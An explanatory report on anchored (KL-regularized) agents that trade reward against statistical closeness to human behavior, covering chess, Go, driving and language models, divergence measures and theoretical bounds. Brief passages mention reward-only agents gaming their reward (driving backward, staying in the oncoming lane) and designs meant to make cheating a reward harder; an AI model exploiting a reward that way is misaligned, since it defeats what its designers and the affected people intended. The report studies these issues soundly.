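# How much performance an agent can gain while staying statistically close to human behavior

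## The question, and the terms needed to follow it

Programs trained to get a high score can end up acting in ways that people would not. One remedy is to also penalize the program during training for departing from a statistical model of human behavior. Researchers have tried this in board games, driving and language models.

Chess is a small, clean example. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) introduced Maia, a family of neural networks that predict the moves of online chess players at a chosen level of skill. Maia1900, one version, learned from players rated 1900 to 1999 on the website Lichess. It predicts the move such a player would make without looking ahead. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) added a little lookahead, 50 short explorations per move. The new version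 scored 88% against plain Maia1900, a lead of roughly 350 points on the Elo rating scale. It also predicted the human players better, with its preferred move matching theirs in 54.3% of positions, up from 53.2%.

So the program became much stronger and slightly more human at the same time. The question is whether an agent can keep gaining performance while staying statistically close to human behavior, or whether large gains eventually require behavior that is plainly not human.

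### Policies, rewards and ways of learning

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In a given chess position, for example, a policy might put 40% on a knight move, 25% on a pawn push and the rest on the other legal moves. Researchers can estimate a human policy from how often players choose each move in a large collection of games. They can then measure the distance between that policy and an agent's.

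*Reward* is the number an agent tries to maximize. In chess, it is the result of the game. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) gave simulated drivers +1 for reaching a destination, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. Because luck and other players affect the outcome, the agent works with expected reward, the average over possible outcomes. A reward covers only what its designers include in it. Cornelisse and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded only for arriving safely may drive backward, slide sideways or stay in the oncoming lane.

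*Imitation learning* trains a policy to predict what people do. The simplest form, behavioral cloning, adjusts the policy to give more probability to the action the person took in each recorded decision. The result is an imitation model, such as Maia1900, whose only training objective is prediction. Such models have a known weakness in long tasks, where a small error leads to a situation that the human records hardly cover and the next prediction is worse.

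In *reinforcement learning*, an agent acts, receives reward, and shifts probability toward the actions that brought more reward. This requires no human examples, so nothing in the method favors human behavior.

In *self-play*, an agent trains against or alongside copies of itself, so its opponents or partners improve as it does. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program for chess, Go and shogi, started with only the rules. It mastered chess within hours and beat the best specialized chess programs of its time, according to the company's head in Hassabis (2026), *From games to biology and beyond*. Chess is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss, and self-play with only a win-or-lose reward is enough there to produce strong play against anyone. In tasks that require coordination, the copies can settle on conventions that work among themselves but fail with people.

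*Tree search* runs after training, each time the agent chooses a move. The usual form, Monte Carlo tree search, explores possible continuations one path at a time. At each position along a path, it selects a move based on how well that move has turned out so far and how probable it is under the underlying policy, with a penalty for moves already tried often. When the path reaches a new position, a neural network estimates which player is better placed, and the search uses that estimate to update the value of every move on the path. The agent then favors the moves from its current position that the search explored most. A single setting controls how much weight the search gives the policy, so a policy learned from people can steer it toward moves that people would consider.

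*Elo* is the rating scale of competitive chess, and only differences between ratings matter. A player who leads by *d* points has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), where a draw counts as half a win. A lead of 100 points means 64%, 200 points 76%, and 400 points about 91%. The 88% in the opening case corresponds to a lead of 346 points. Ratings hold only within the pool of players that produced them, so a 1900 rating on Lichess doesn't indicate the same strength as a 1900 rating in official tournaments. Similarly, a lead measured against one program may not be the same size in games against people.

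### The anchored objective

Combining the two aims takes one more ingredient, the *anchor policy*, written τ. This is a fixed policy, usually an imitation model, from which departures cost the agent something. An anchored agent looks for the policy that makes this quantity as large as possible:

*expected reward − λ × (divergence from the anchor policy)*

The divergence is usually KL divergence, the average log ratio of the probabilities that two policies give to actions, measured in nats. The penalty weight λ is the amount of reward the agent will give up to avoid one nat. Suppose a win counts as 1 and λ is 0.1. A change of style that adds half a nat of divergence over a game is then worth making only if it raises the expected score by more than 0.05, or five extra wins in a hundred games. With a very large λ the agent copies the anchor, and with λ at zero it is unanchored and guided only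 by reward.

The penalty can be applied during training or when the agent chooses an action. Cornelisse and colleagues applied it during training. They fitted an imitation model to recordings of human driving, froze it, and then penalized a self-play agent for differing from it. Language-model developers have done much the same, penalizing the model for differing from its version before reinforcement learning. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, call ChatGPT the most prominent example.

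In the chess case, the penalty is implicit in the search algorithm. Grill and colleagues showed in 2020 that Monte Carlo tree search guided by a policy approximately solves a problem of this kind, trading expected reward against closeness to the guiding policy. Jacob and colleagues applied this result by using a human policy as the guide.

### Why the answer matters

An agent that shares a task with people has to be predictable to them. Jacob and colleagues give the example of a four-way stop, where a self-driving car should follow human drivers' existing convention, no matter how good its own solution is. Predictability also matters in a cooperative game, where a partner has to guess what a move was meant to convey.

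Learners have a different reason. Superhuman programs are hard to learn from when their moves make no sense to a human player, even if the player can question the program's analysis. A program that plays somewhat better than its student, in a style the student recognizes, could be a more useful teacher. *Chessformer* (Monroe et al., 2026), which introduced the newest Maia model, lists teaching and tutoring among the uses of predicting human moves, along with capturing natural mistakes and tracing how players change as they improve.

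Staying close to human behavior also matters for safety. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced AI trained only to imitate people would very likely not cause human extinction. They reason that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept extinction. A system that gained such control and accepted extinction would be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and training strongly discourages poor imitation.

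Imitation alone may not perform well enough to compete with other methods. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) argues that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source, so imitation is likely to lose out in the long run. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly argues that there is no reason to expect a purely imitative model to generalize beyond the ability of the people it copies.

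Anchored agents are an attempt to get some of both. A related proposal, the quantilizer, picks at random from a top percentile of actions ranked by expected value, instead of always taking the best one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the intuition behind such designs: cheating the reward should take more optimization than finding the behavior the designers wanted. Cohen and colleagues doubt that an anchored agent keeps much of the imitator's safety. They worry that it could stay close to an imitation model without staying close to the people the model imitates. If useful gains required large departures from the imitation model, though, the proposal would be in trouble even if that worry proved unfounded.

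### Two hypotheses

The *correction hypothesis* holds that most of the gain comes from fixing a few decisions. On this view, a 1900-rated player already chooses sensible moves in most positions and loses games through occasional errors. An agent that corrected only those errors would win far more often, even though its move probabilities would change very little on average across all positions.

Some older observations are consistent with this. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* attributes the cases where imitation has led to superhuman performance to running human sequences of actions faster, more reliably and with fewer inconsistencies. Jacob and colleagues report that the weakest Maia models, when set to favor their most likely moves, appear to outplay the people they copy, because averaging over many players cancels out each player's individual mistakes. *Matilda* (2026),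 a chess system with a replication in Go, starts with a predictor of human moves and models strong play as deviations from it. This modeling choice leaves open how large the deviations have to be.

The opening case is weaker support than it looks, because the rise of about one point in matched moves is a net figure. Search could have changed many moves, gaining matches in some positions and losing them in others.

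The *departure hypothesis* holds that performing beyond human level requires actions that people would almost never take. The best-known example is from March 2016, when AlphaGo, an earlier Google DeepMind program, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles in Go, by four games to one. Professional commentators at first thought its 37th move in the second game was a mistake. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page puts the chance of that move at 1 in 10,000. Fan Hui, the European champion who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo five months earlier, explains in Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo* that this was AlphaGo's estimate of how likely a player was to choose it. If superhuman play depends on making such moves regularly, penalizing unlikely actions would suppress the moves that make the agent superhuman.

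A move can be very improbable and still be within human reach, though. Lee won the fourth game with the help of his own Move 78, to which Google DeepMind gives the same odds of 1 in 10,000. A single rare move also adds little to an agent's average divergence from human play. An agent certain to play such a move adds about 9.2 nats, the natural logarithm of 10,000. Spread over the hundred or so moves that one side makes in a long game, that is less than a tenth of a nat per move. The number of such moves the agent needs is therefore what matters.

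The two hypotheses predict different curves of reward against divergence. If strength comes mainly from correction, reward should climb steeply over the first small stretch of divergence and then level off. If it comes mainly from departure, reward should stall near human level until the agent is allowed to move far from its anchor. Both could be right over different ranges, with corrections bringing an agent up to good human play and departures producing the gains beyond it. The task also matters. An odd move in chess does no harm if it wins, but odd driving among human drivers can cause crashes, so staying close to convention may itself earn reward there.

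### Three baselines

"The agent improved" can mean three things, and reports of large gains are easy to misread when the comparison goes unstated.

*Gain over the imitation model* is the most modest of them. The 88% score in the opening case is a gain of this kind. Such a gain can sound more impressive than it is, because imitation models are often weaker than the people who supplied the data. Jacob and colleagues put Maia1900 hundreds of Elo points below the players it imitates, except in very fast games, where people have little time to think. They also note that Go programs trained purely by imitation had not passed mid-expert level on online servers, although their training games came from top experts. A plausible reason is that strong players calculate before they move, while a network that answers in one step is trained on the resulting moves without learning to do the calculation.

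*Gain over the people it imitates* is harder to establish. An extra 346 points would take Maia1900 just past its players if it starts 300 points below them, but would still leave it weaker if it starts 500 below. Jacob and colleagues did not test the improved version against people, so their experiment does not show which is the case. Their data do complicate the idea of "departure from human behavior", however. Search improved Maia's predictions most for players rated above the group it had trained on, so some of the movement away from the anchor was toward better human players.

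"Superhuman" means *gain over the best people*, which AlphaGo and AlphaZero achieved. In the opening case, a 1900-level model gains 350 points, which leaves it far below the world's best chess players, whose official ratings are above 2800. The ratings come from different pools, but no reasonable adjustment for that would close the gap.

The correction hypothesis predicts a large gain over an imitation model with little divergence. Such a gain would not be evidence against the departure hypothesis, which concerns strength beyond that of the best people. Testing the departure hypothesis requires an agent that beats the best people and a measurement of how much its play differs from theirs.

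## How closeness to human behavior is measured

Researchers measure how far an agent's play is from people's in several ways, and two of these measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same agent. "Stayed close to human play" may refer to any of them, so interpreting an experiment depends on knowing which one it used.

### KL divergence in two directions

In a hypothetical chess position with three candidate moves, the anchor policy plays a knight move 60% of the time, a pawn push 39% and a queen sacrifice 1%. A risky agent departs from this policy by playing the sacrifice 20% of the time, and a narrow agent does so by playing the knight move almost always.

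| Policy | Knight move | Pawn push | Queen sacrifice | KL, agent to anchor | KL, anchor to agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 60% | 39% | 1% | – | – |
| Risky agent | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.43 nats | 0.18 nats |
| Narrow agent | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.44 nats | 1.13 nats |

Write π for the agent's policy. The divergence from agent to anchor weights each action's log ratio by how often the agent takes that action:

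*KL(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) × ln(π(a) / τ(a))*

For the risky agent this is 0.50 × ln(0.50/0.60) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.39) + 0.20 × ln(0.20/0.01), or −0.09 − 0.08 + 0.60 = 0.43 nats. All of it comes from the sacrifice, which the agent plays twenty times as often as the anchor does.

The divergence from anchor to agent, KL(τ‖π), swaps the two policies and weights each log by the anchor's probabilities. For the risky agent, it is 0.60 × ln(0.60/0.50) + 0.39 × ln(0.39/0.30) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.20), or 0.11 + 0.10 − 0.03 = 0.18 nats. The sacrifice has little effect on the total because the anchor gives it a weight of only 1%.

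For the narrow agent, the anchor-to-agent divergence is the larger of the two. The agent almost never plays the pawn push, which the anchor plays 39% of the time, and that move alone adds 1.43 nats. The agent-to-anchor divergence is about the same for the narrow agent as for the risky one.

The agent-to-anchor divergence mainly penalizes actions that people almost never take, while the anchor-to-agent divergence mainly penalizes leaving out actions that people do take. An agent that always played the knight move would have an agent-to-anchor divergence of only 0.51 nats, but its anchor-to-agent divergence would be infinite.

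Both versions are in use. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the agent-to-anchor version, often called reverse KL, as the usual penalty for language models. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, penalized simulated drivers in the anchor-to-agent direction. Jacob and colleagues use both. Their tree search for chess and Go approximately penalizes the anchor-to-agent divergence, and their algorithm for the board game Diplomacy penalizes the agent-to-anchor divergence. The two divergences are nearly equal when the policies are very similar, so the choice matters most for agents that have moved far from the anchor. Under the agent-to-anchor version, an agent can become far more predictable than any person while incurring only a modest penalty.

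### Predicting the move a person made

Calculating KL divergence requires the probability of every possible move for both the agent and humans. Researchers usually have only one recorded human move in each position, so they test how well a policy predicts those moves.

The most common test is top-1 accuracy, the share of positions in which the policy's most likely move is the one the person played. The best published figure for online chess is 57.1%, from the largest Maia-3 model in *Chessformer*. Even a perfect model would score below 100% when people choose different moves in the same position. If people chose among the three moves above with probabilities of 60%, 39% and 1%, a model with those exact probabilities would predict the knight move and be right 60% of the time, and no model could do better without more information about the individual player.

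The ceiling on accuracy for chess as a whole is the probability of the move people play most often, averaged over positions. Its value is unknown and depends on which positions are included. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) reports its lowest accuracy about 25 moves into the game and attributes this to the wider choice of plans in the middle game. The test that produced the 57.1% figure excludes opening moves, which a model can easily memorize, and all moves after either player's clock first drops below 30 seconds.

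Move-matching accuracy also has a floor. The original Maia paper, *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, found that a strong version of the chess engine Leela matched 40% of human moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. Leela learned from self-play and has no model of people, but it matches many of their moves because good moves are often obvious. Since the range runs from about 40% to a ceiling well short of 100%, a gain of one or two percentage points is more substantial than it looks.

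More seriously, top-1 accuracy ignores all but an agent's most likely move. The knight move is the most likely one for the anchor, the risky agent and the narrow agent, so all three score 60%.

Real models can also have similar accuracy but different blunder rates. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, trained two nearly identical imitation models, one of which was given the players' clock times. Top-1 accuracy was 56.2% with the clock and 55.5% without it. In positions where players had less than 5% of their starting time left, people blundered 11.6% of the time, compared with 11.4% for moves sampled from the clock-aware model and 9.5% for the other model. When the researchers gave the clock-aware model false clock times showing plenty of time left in the same positions, its blunder rate fell to 9.0%.

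The model without clock information was also slightly too weak when players had plenty of time, because it had learned one average policy that matched neither hurried nor unhurried play.

Cross-entropy picks up such differences. It is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the policy gave to the move the person played, so it rises sharply when a policy gives a common human move almost no probability. If people again follow the 60/39/1 split, a perfect model has a cross-entropy of 0.72 nats, the risky agent 0.90 and the narrow agent 1.85. Even the perfect model's cross-entropy is above zero because people's choices are themselves uncertain. That uncertainty, called entropy, is 0.72 nats here.

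The excess over 0.72 is 0.18 for the risky agent and 1.13 for the narrow one, matching the last column of the table. Lambert derives the general result that cross-entropy on human data equals the divergence from people to the policy plus the entropy of human behavior, which is the same for every policy. Researchers can therefore tell which of two policies is closer to people, and by how many nats, without knowing the human probabilities, as long as they test both policies on the same positions.

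*UniMaia* (2026), which describes a chess model steered by written instructions, defines a third score, expected accuracy, as the probability the policy gives to the human's move. This score favors narrow policies. In the example, the narrow agent has an expected accuracy of 59%, while a policy that reproduces the human probabilities perfectly gets only 51%. An agent that varies its moves exactly as people do will often pick a different move from the person it is compared with.

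An agent can also fail in the opposite way, by matching the distribution of human moves but missing the top move, and a recent experiment may show this on a large scale. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) adapted an imitation model to each of 16 historical champions and then added tree search. Search cut the average top-1 accuracy from 45.5% to 26.3%, but by another measure it made the agents more like the champions. The researchers compressed each move into a point on a map, divided the map into 225 cells, and compared how often the agent's and the champion's moves fell in each cell. They used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and runs from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. Search reduced it from 0.141 to 0.101.

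The second result deserves less weight than the first. The map pools moves from all positions, so an agent can match it while choosing the wrong move in most positions. Sogliuzzo and colleagues also warn that search and compression may smooth the distributions and make them look alike. A 19-point loss in accuracy is hard to explain by natural human variety alone.

### Distance from the anchor and distance from people

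The anchor is only an imperfect model of people, although the report so far has treated it as human behavior itself. An agent can therefore move closer to the anchor while moving further from how people actually behave, or the reverse.

Suppose strong players choose among three moves with probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%. The imitation model, which serves as the anchor, doesn't calculate ahead and misjudges the position, giving 40%, 55% and 5%. After a little search shows that the first move is better, the agent shifts to 65%, 30% and 5%. It is now 0.13 nats from the anchor. The divergence from the human probabilities to the policy is 0.19 nats for the anchor but less than 0.01 for the agent. The penalty counts the shift as a departure from human play, although it brings the agent almost all the way to the human probabilities.

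Jacob and colleagues added lookahead to Maia in chess and also tested search in Go. In both games top-1 accuracy improved, and so did cross-entropy once they had converted the search results into suitable probabilities. The improvement in cross-entropy matters more, because a lower cross-entropy on the same positions means a smaller divergence from human play across all possible moves.

In driving, part of the anchor's error comes from the data. Cornelisse and Vinitsky had to infer steering and acceleration from recorded vehicle positions. When they replayed these inferred actions in the simulator, the car left the road more than 12% of the time. The real drivers presumably left the road far less often. Agents anchored to a model of this data learned to ignore many of the bad actions and left the road 2 to 4% of the time. This made their behavior less like the anchor's but, at least in this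 respect, more like the drivers'.

Cohen and colleagues worry that an imitation model may give too much probability to something no person would do. The agent could then do it with little increase in its divergence from the model. A small divergence from the imitation model is therefore weaker evidence of human-like behavior than a low cross-entropy on fresh human data.

Human behavior also varies from person to person. Świechowski and Ślęzak (2025), in *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments*, put human diversity first in their list of thirteen obstacles to human-like game agents. A beginner, a professional and someone playing for fun all behave differently. *Chessformer* notes that earlier research could identify individual chess players from just a few of their games. An average over many players may not describe any of them, and every real player is some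 distance from it.

It therefore makes sense to compare an agent's divergence from people with the divergence between people. In the champions study, the average divergence was 0.046 between two sets of games by the same champion and at least 0.101 between games by different champions. The agents with search averaged 0.101 from the champions they imitated. Even on the measure that favored them, they resembled those champions only about as much as the two most similar champions resembled each other.

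### Closeness per move and per game

A divergence can be measured for one decision or for a whole episode, such as a game, a drive or a written answer. The divergence for an episode is the sum of the divergences for its decisions, averaged over the situations the agent encounters. A chess agent that averages 0.05 nats per move is 2 nats from its anchor over a 40-move game. A language model's decisions are tokens, the short pieces of text it produces one at a time, and Lambert's sample code adds up the log ratios of all the tokens in an answer.

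Confusing nats per move with nats per game can easily produce a hundredfold error. A limit of one nat per game is strict, but the same limit per move allows play that looks nothing like the anchor's. Figures from different fields are also hard to compare, because designers partly choose how much behavior counts as one decision. Cornelisse and Vinitsky's simulated drivers act ten times a second, so 0.05 nats per decision would add up to 4 nats in eight seconds.

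A nat can be understood as a unit of evidence for telling the agent from a person. If the anchor is a perfect model of people, an ideal observer who knows both policies exactly can start with even odds and update them after each move. The observer multiplies the odds that the player is the agent by π(a)/τ(a), the agent's probability of playing that move divided by the anchor's. When the agent is playing, the natural log of the odds grows by an average of KL(π‖τ) per move. It has to grow by ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, for the odds to reach 1,000 to 1.

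At 0.01 nats per move, that takes about 690 moves, or 17 games of 40 moves. At 0.1 nats per move, it takes about 69 moves, or less than two games. These are averages, and the evidence varies widely by chance. When the divergence per move is small, the evidence after 690 moves is 6.9 nats, give or take about 3.7.

By the same reasoning, each direction of KL divergence measures how fast an observer gathers evidence of who is playing. The agent-to-anchor divergence is the rate when the agent is playing, and the anchor-to-agent divergence is the rate when a person is playing.

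Whether an agent counts as statistically close to human behavior therefore depends on how much of its play is observed. An agent that differs from human play by 0.01 nats per move would pass as human in a single game but stand out over a season. A website with thousands of games from one account could detect an even smaller difference.

Real observers don't know either policy, so they need more evidence than the ideal observer, and how much more depends on their method. Świechowski and Ślęzak trained a neural network to separate people from bots in a tactical war game, using both numerical data and the positions of units on the map. It reached an F1 score of 0.92, where 1 means no missed bots and no false alarms. An earlier method that used only the numerical data scored 0.58. When a detector fails to identify an agent, the reason may be that the detector is poor.

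### Paths, traffic and human judges

In driving and robotics, many slightly different actions lead to nearly the same result, and researchers often compare results instead of action probabilities. The simplest measure is displacement, the average distance between the agent's path and the path a person took in the same scene. Cornelisse and Vinitsky used a version in which the agent is given the person's destination, and found that anchoring cut the error by about 60%. But each scene has only one recorded path, and a person who drove the same stretch again would not repeat it exactly, so even a perfect imitator would show some error.

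Realism scores for simulated traffic avoid this problem by comparing distributions. The simulator runs a recorded scene many times, and the score is higher if the recorded speeds, gaps between vehicles and similar features are common in the simulated runs.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, studied a simulated robot hand that opens doors, hammers nails, twirls a pen and moves a ball. One of their measures aligns two movements in time, stretching or compressing them where needed, and adds up the remaining differences. They scaled it so that 1 means as similar to human movements as human movements are to one another, and 0 means as similar as random movements are. A standard reinforcement learning agent trained without human data averaged −0.49, which is less human-like than random motion.

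They then asked 19 people to watch pairs of videos, one of a human demonstration and one of an agent, and to pick the human. An agent indistinguishable from a person would be picked half the time. Plain reinforcement learning agents were picked 13 to 24% of the time. The best of the new agents, which had to build its behavior from short sequences of human movement, was picked 39% of the time, but it succeeded at the tasks less often than its unrestricted counterpart, 52% of the time against 68%. *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* (Luqman, Nizamani and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with 22 judges, raised the share of times the agent was picked to 43% and the success rate to 61%.

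The imitation model in the first of these tests won only 24% of its comparisons, no more than the best plain reinforcement learning agent. It was trained only on human actions but completed the tasks just 11% of the time, while the human demonstrators it was compared with could open the door. When small errors compound, an agent can imitate individual actions fairly well and still behave in a way that does not look human, so some pursuit of reward may be needed for human-likeness.

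In *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent*, Harini S I, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a blind test of a chess-playing agent. They connected a language model to a chess engine in two ways. One version read the engine's internal state directly, and the other received only a written summary of the engine's output. Both had the same training, with a reward that included matching human moves. The judges were 12 club players rated at least 1700 who had shown in a screening test that they could often spot a machine. They watched clips of five moves per side, without clock times, and said which player was the AI.

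Judges picked out the first version in 39% of trials and the text-only version in 72%, where guessing would give 50%. Each judge saw ten clips, for a total of at most 120 judgments across all conditions, so the 39% is probably consistent with guessing and doesn't show that the agent seemed more human than the humans.

The clips were also very short. If the agent differed from people by 0.1 nats per move, ten moves would give even an ideal observer odds of only about 2.7 to 1 on which player was the machine. Over two full games, that observer would identify the agent. The 72% figure is more informative, because a difference that people notice within ten moves must be large.

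Judges recognized the text-only version mostly by its consistency. They wrote that its moves "felt too consistent" and that it "never played a dubious move". Świechowski and Ślęzak report the same of shooting games, where perfect aim marks a player as a bot. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) says more generally that a Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person, discourages highly intelligent behavior because being too clever reveals the machine. For agents meant to outplay people, such a test therefore confuses performance with closeness to human behavior. A superhuman agent could fail a blind test because it never errs, even if each of its moves is one that a strong player would often choose.

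## How much reward a given divergence can buy, in theory

For any anchor policy and set of action values, the divergence from the anchor determines the maximum reward an agent can reach. This limit is mathematical, so no training method can exceed it. In this section, divergence means the agent-to-anchor divergence, KL(π‖τ), unless the other direction is specified.

### The best anchored policy

For a single decision, with Q(a) as the expected reward of action a, the anchored objective is

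*Σ π(a) × Q(a) − λ × KL(π‖τ)*

The solution, written ρ here, multiplies each anchor probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's value:

*ρ(a) = τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z*

Z is the sum of τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ) over all actions, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The resulting distribution is called an exponential tilt of the anchor.

The proof is short. Writing out KL(π‖ρ) from its definition and rearranging shows that, for every policy π,

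*objective = λ × ln Z − λ × KL(π‖ρ)*

The first term is the same for all policies. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the objective is largest when π equals ρ. Dymetman (2026) derives the formula from these facts alone in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*. He traces it to work by Todorov and Kappen in control theory in the 2000s, and says researchers tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

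The tilt changes the odds between two actions only if their values differ. If people play one of two equally good moves three times as often as the other, so does the agent.

In the earlier chess position, suppose the knight move, the pawn push and the queen sacrifice have expected scores of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.80. The best move is then the queen sacrifice, which people almost never choose.

| Policy | Knight move | Pawn push | Queen sacrifice | Expected score | KL from anchor |
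|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.542 | 0 |
| λ = 0.5 | 54.8% | 43.5% | 1.7% | 0.549 | 0.007 nats |
| λ = 0.1 | 32.2% | 57.0% | 10.8% | 0.589 | 0.27 nats |
| λ = 0.03 | 0.3% | 4.7% | 95.0% | 0.790 | 4.21 nats |

With λ at 0.1, the agent mostly moves probability from one ordinary move to a better ordinary move. It plays the sacrifice regularly only when λ is much smaller, and the divergence is then about fifteen times as large. Each extra nat of divergence adds reward at a rate of 0.5 near the λ = 0.5 row, but only 0.03 near the last row.

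In a game of many moves, the formula still holds at each move if Q(a) also subtracts the penalties the agent expects to incur later. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) sets out this version and shows that any other policy falls short of the best one by λ times its expected divergence from the best policy, summed over the episode.

### The square-root rule

When λ is large, the agent stays near the anchor and the exponential is almost a straight line. The best policy is then approximately

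*ρ(a) ≈ τ(a) × (1 + (Q(a) − m)/λ)*

where m is the anchor's own expected reward. Let V be the variance of Q under the anchor, which measures how much the anchor's options differ in value, weighted by how often it takes them. Substituting the approximate policy into the definitions of reward and divergence gives a gain of about V/λ and a divergence of about V/(2λ²). Eliminating λ leaves

*gain ≈ √(2 × V × KL)*

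Lam (2013) proved this rule in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems* while studying how wrong a forecast, such as a customer's waiting time in a queue, could be if the model behind it was slightly off. Finding the worst forecast within a given KL divergence of the model is the same calculation as finding the best policy within a given KL divergence of the anchor. The proof requires that the options differ in value and that extremely large values are sufficiently rare.

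In the chess example, the standard deviation of Q (the square root of V) is 0.055. The rule predicts a gain of 0.0064 for the λ = 0.5 policy, and the true gain is 0.0065. The rule underestimates the gain more as λ falls, predicting 0.041 when the true gain is 0.047 at λ = 0.1, and 0.16 when it is 0.25 at λ = 0.03. Lam's next term, which is positive when an option the anchor rarely chooses is far better than the rest, explains most of the shortfall. Including it raises the λ = 0.1 prediction to 0.047.

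Because the gain grows with the square root of the divergence, a quarter of the divergence gives half of the gain. In the example, the first hundredth of a nat adds about 0.008 to the expected score, and the next hundredth adds only 0.003. The correction hypothesis predicts this steep early climb, but the climb appears for any anchor whose options differ in value, so it doesn't confirm the hypothesis by itself. The height of the climb is more informative. If the standard deviation of Q is 0.1 in one position and 0.01 in another, the same small divergence gives ten times as much gain in the first. Where all the moves people consider are about equally good, an agent that stays close to human behavior can gain almost nothing.

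Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, turned the approximation into an upper bound that holds at any divergence, provided very high rewards under the anchor are no more common than under a bell curve. The bound replaces the variance with a spread parameter σ², which can be larger. For a game scored from 0 to 1, σ is at most 0.5, so the gain can't exceed √(KL/2). An agent limited to 0.02 nats per game can therefore raise its expected score by at most 0.10, whatever the algorithm. If very high rewards are more common than the condition allows, the bound gains a term proportional to the divergence, and the returns to further divergence fall off more slowly.

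### Raising a success rate

Many tasks end in plain success or failure. Suppose the anchor succeeds with probability p and the agent with a higher probability q. The agent's divergence over the whole episode is then at least

*q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))*

This is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one landing heads with probability q and the other with probability p. The bound holds because reducing everything that happened to a yes-or-no question cannot increase a KL divergence, a standard fact that *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) uses in its proofs. The difference in success rates therefore requires the agent to diverge from the anchor by at least this much, however else their behavior differs.

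| Anchor's success rate | Agent's success rate | Least divergence per episode | Per move, over 40 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 0.33 nats | 0.008 nats |
| 10% | 90% | 1.76 nats | 0.044 nats |
| 1% | 90% | 3.82 nats | 0.096 nats |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 90% | 12.1 nats | 0.30 nats |

The top row matches the 88% that Maia1900 scored against its plain version when Jacob and colleagues added search to it. In principle, an agent could gain that much with a divergence of 0.008 nats per move, which an ideal observer would need about 20 games to detect at odds of 1,000 to 1. The agent with search may well have diverged much more, and the bound shows only that it didn't have to for a gain of this size.

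The minimum divergence needed to reach a 90% success rate rises slowly as the anchor's success rate falls, by about 2.1 nats for each tenfold drop. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) apply the bound in *Mining or Synthesis?* to mathematics problems that a language model solves only once in N attempts, and find that the minimum divergence grows with the logarithm of N.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that the exponential tilt reaches this minimum exactly when the agent can choose among complete outcomes. Guaranteeing success requires a divergence of −ln p, where p is the anchor's success rate. That is 0.69 nats when p is 50%, 2.3 when it is 10%, and 13.8 when it is one in a million. Of the policies that always succeed, the one closest to the anchor is the anchor with its failures removed and its successes left in their original proportions. In chess, an agent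 that could choose whole games would pick at random from the games the anchor wins.

The effect of a fixed penalty weight depends heavily on the starting success rate. If success earns a reward of 1 and λ is 0.1, the tilt raises a 10% success rate to 99.96%, but raises a one-in-a-million rate to only 2.2%. Dymetman calculates that a designer aiming for 90% success needs a λ of about 0.23 if the anchor succeeds 10% of the time and 0.45 if it succeeds half the time.

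### When the minimum is out of reach

The lower bound always holds, but an agent can reach it only if it controls all the randomness in the task and can tell good actions from bad.

Suppose the anchor chooses evenly between two moves, one that wins 60% of the time and one that wins 40%, so it wins half its games. According to the bound, raising its win rate to 60% requires a divergence of at least 0.02 nats. But the agent can reach 60%, its maximum, only by always playing the better move, which requires ln 2, or 0.69 nats, about 34 times as much. The agent could reach the bound if it could also make favorable replies and dice rolls slightly more frequent.

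Errors in the agent's estimates can be worse, because the agent then diverges from the anchor without gaining any reward. In the three-move example, suppose the queen sacrifice is really worth 0.30 but the agent estimates it at 0.80. At λ = 0.1 the agent diverges by 0.27 nats and scores 0.535, slightly below the anchor's 0.537. At λ = 0.03 it plays the sacrifice 95% of the time and its score drops to 0.31. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) shows that the exact loss in such cases, measured by the anchored objective, is λ times the divergence between the policy the agent adopts and the one it would have adopted with correct values.

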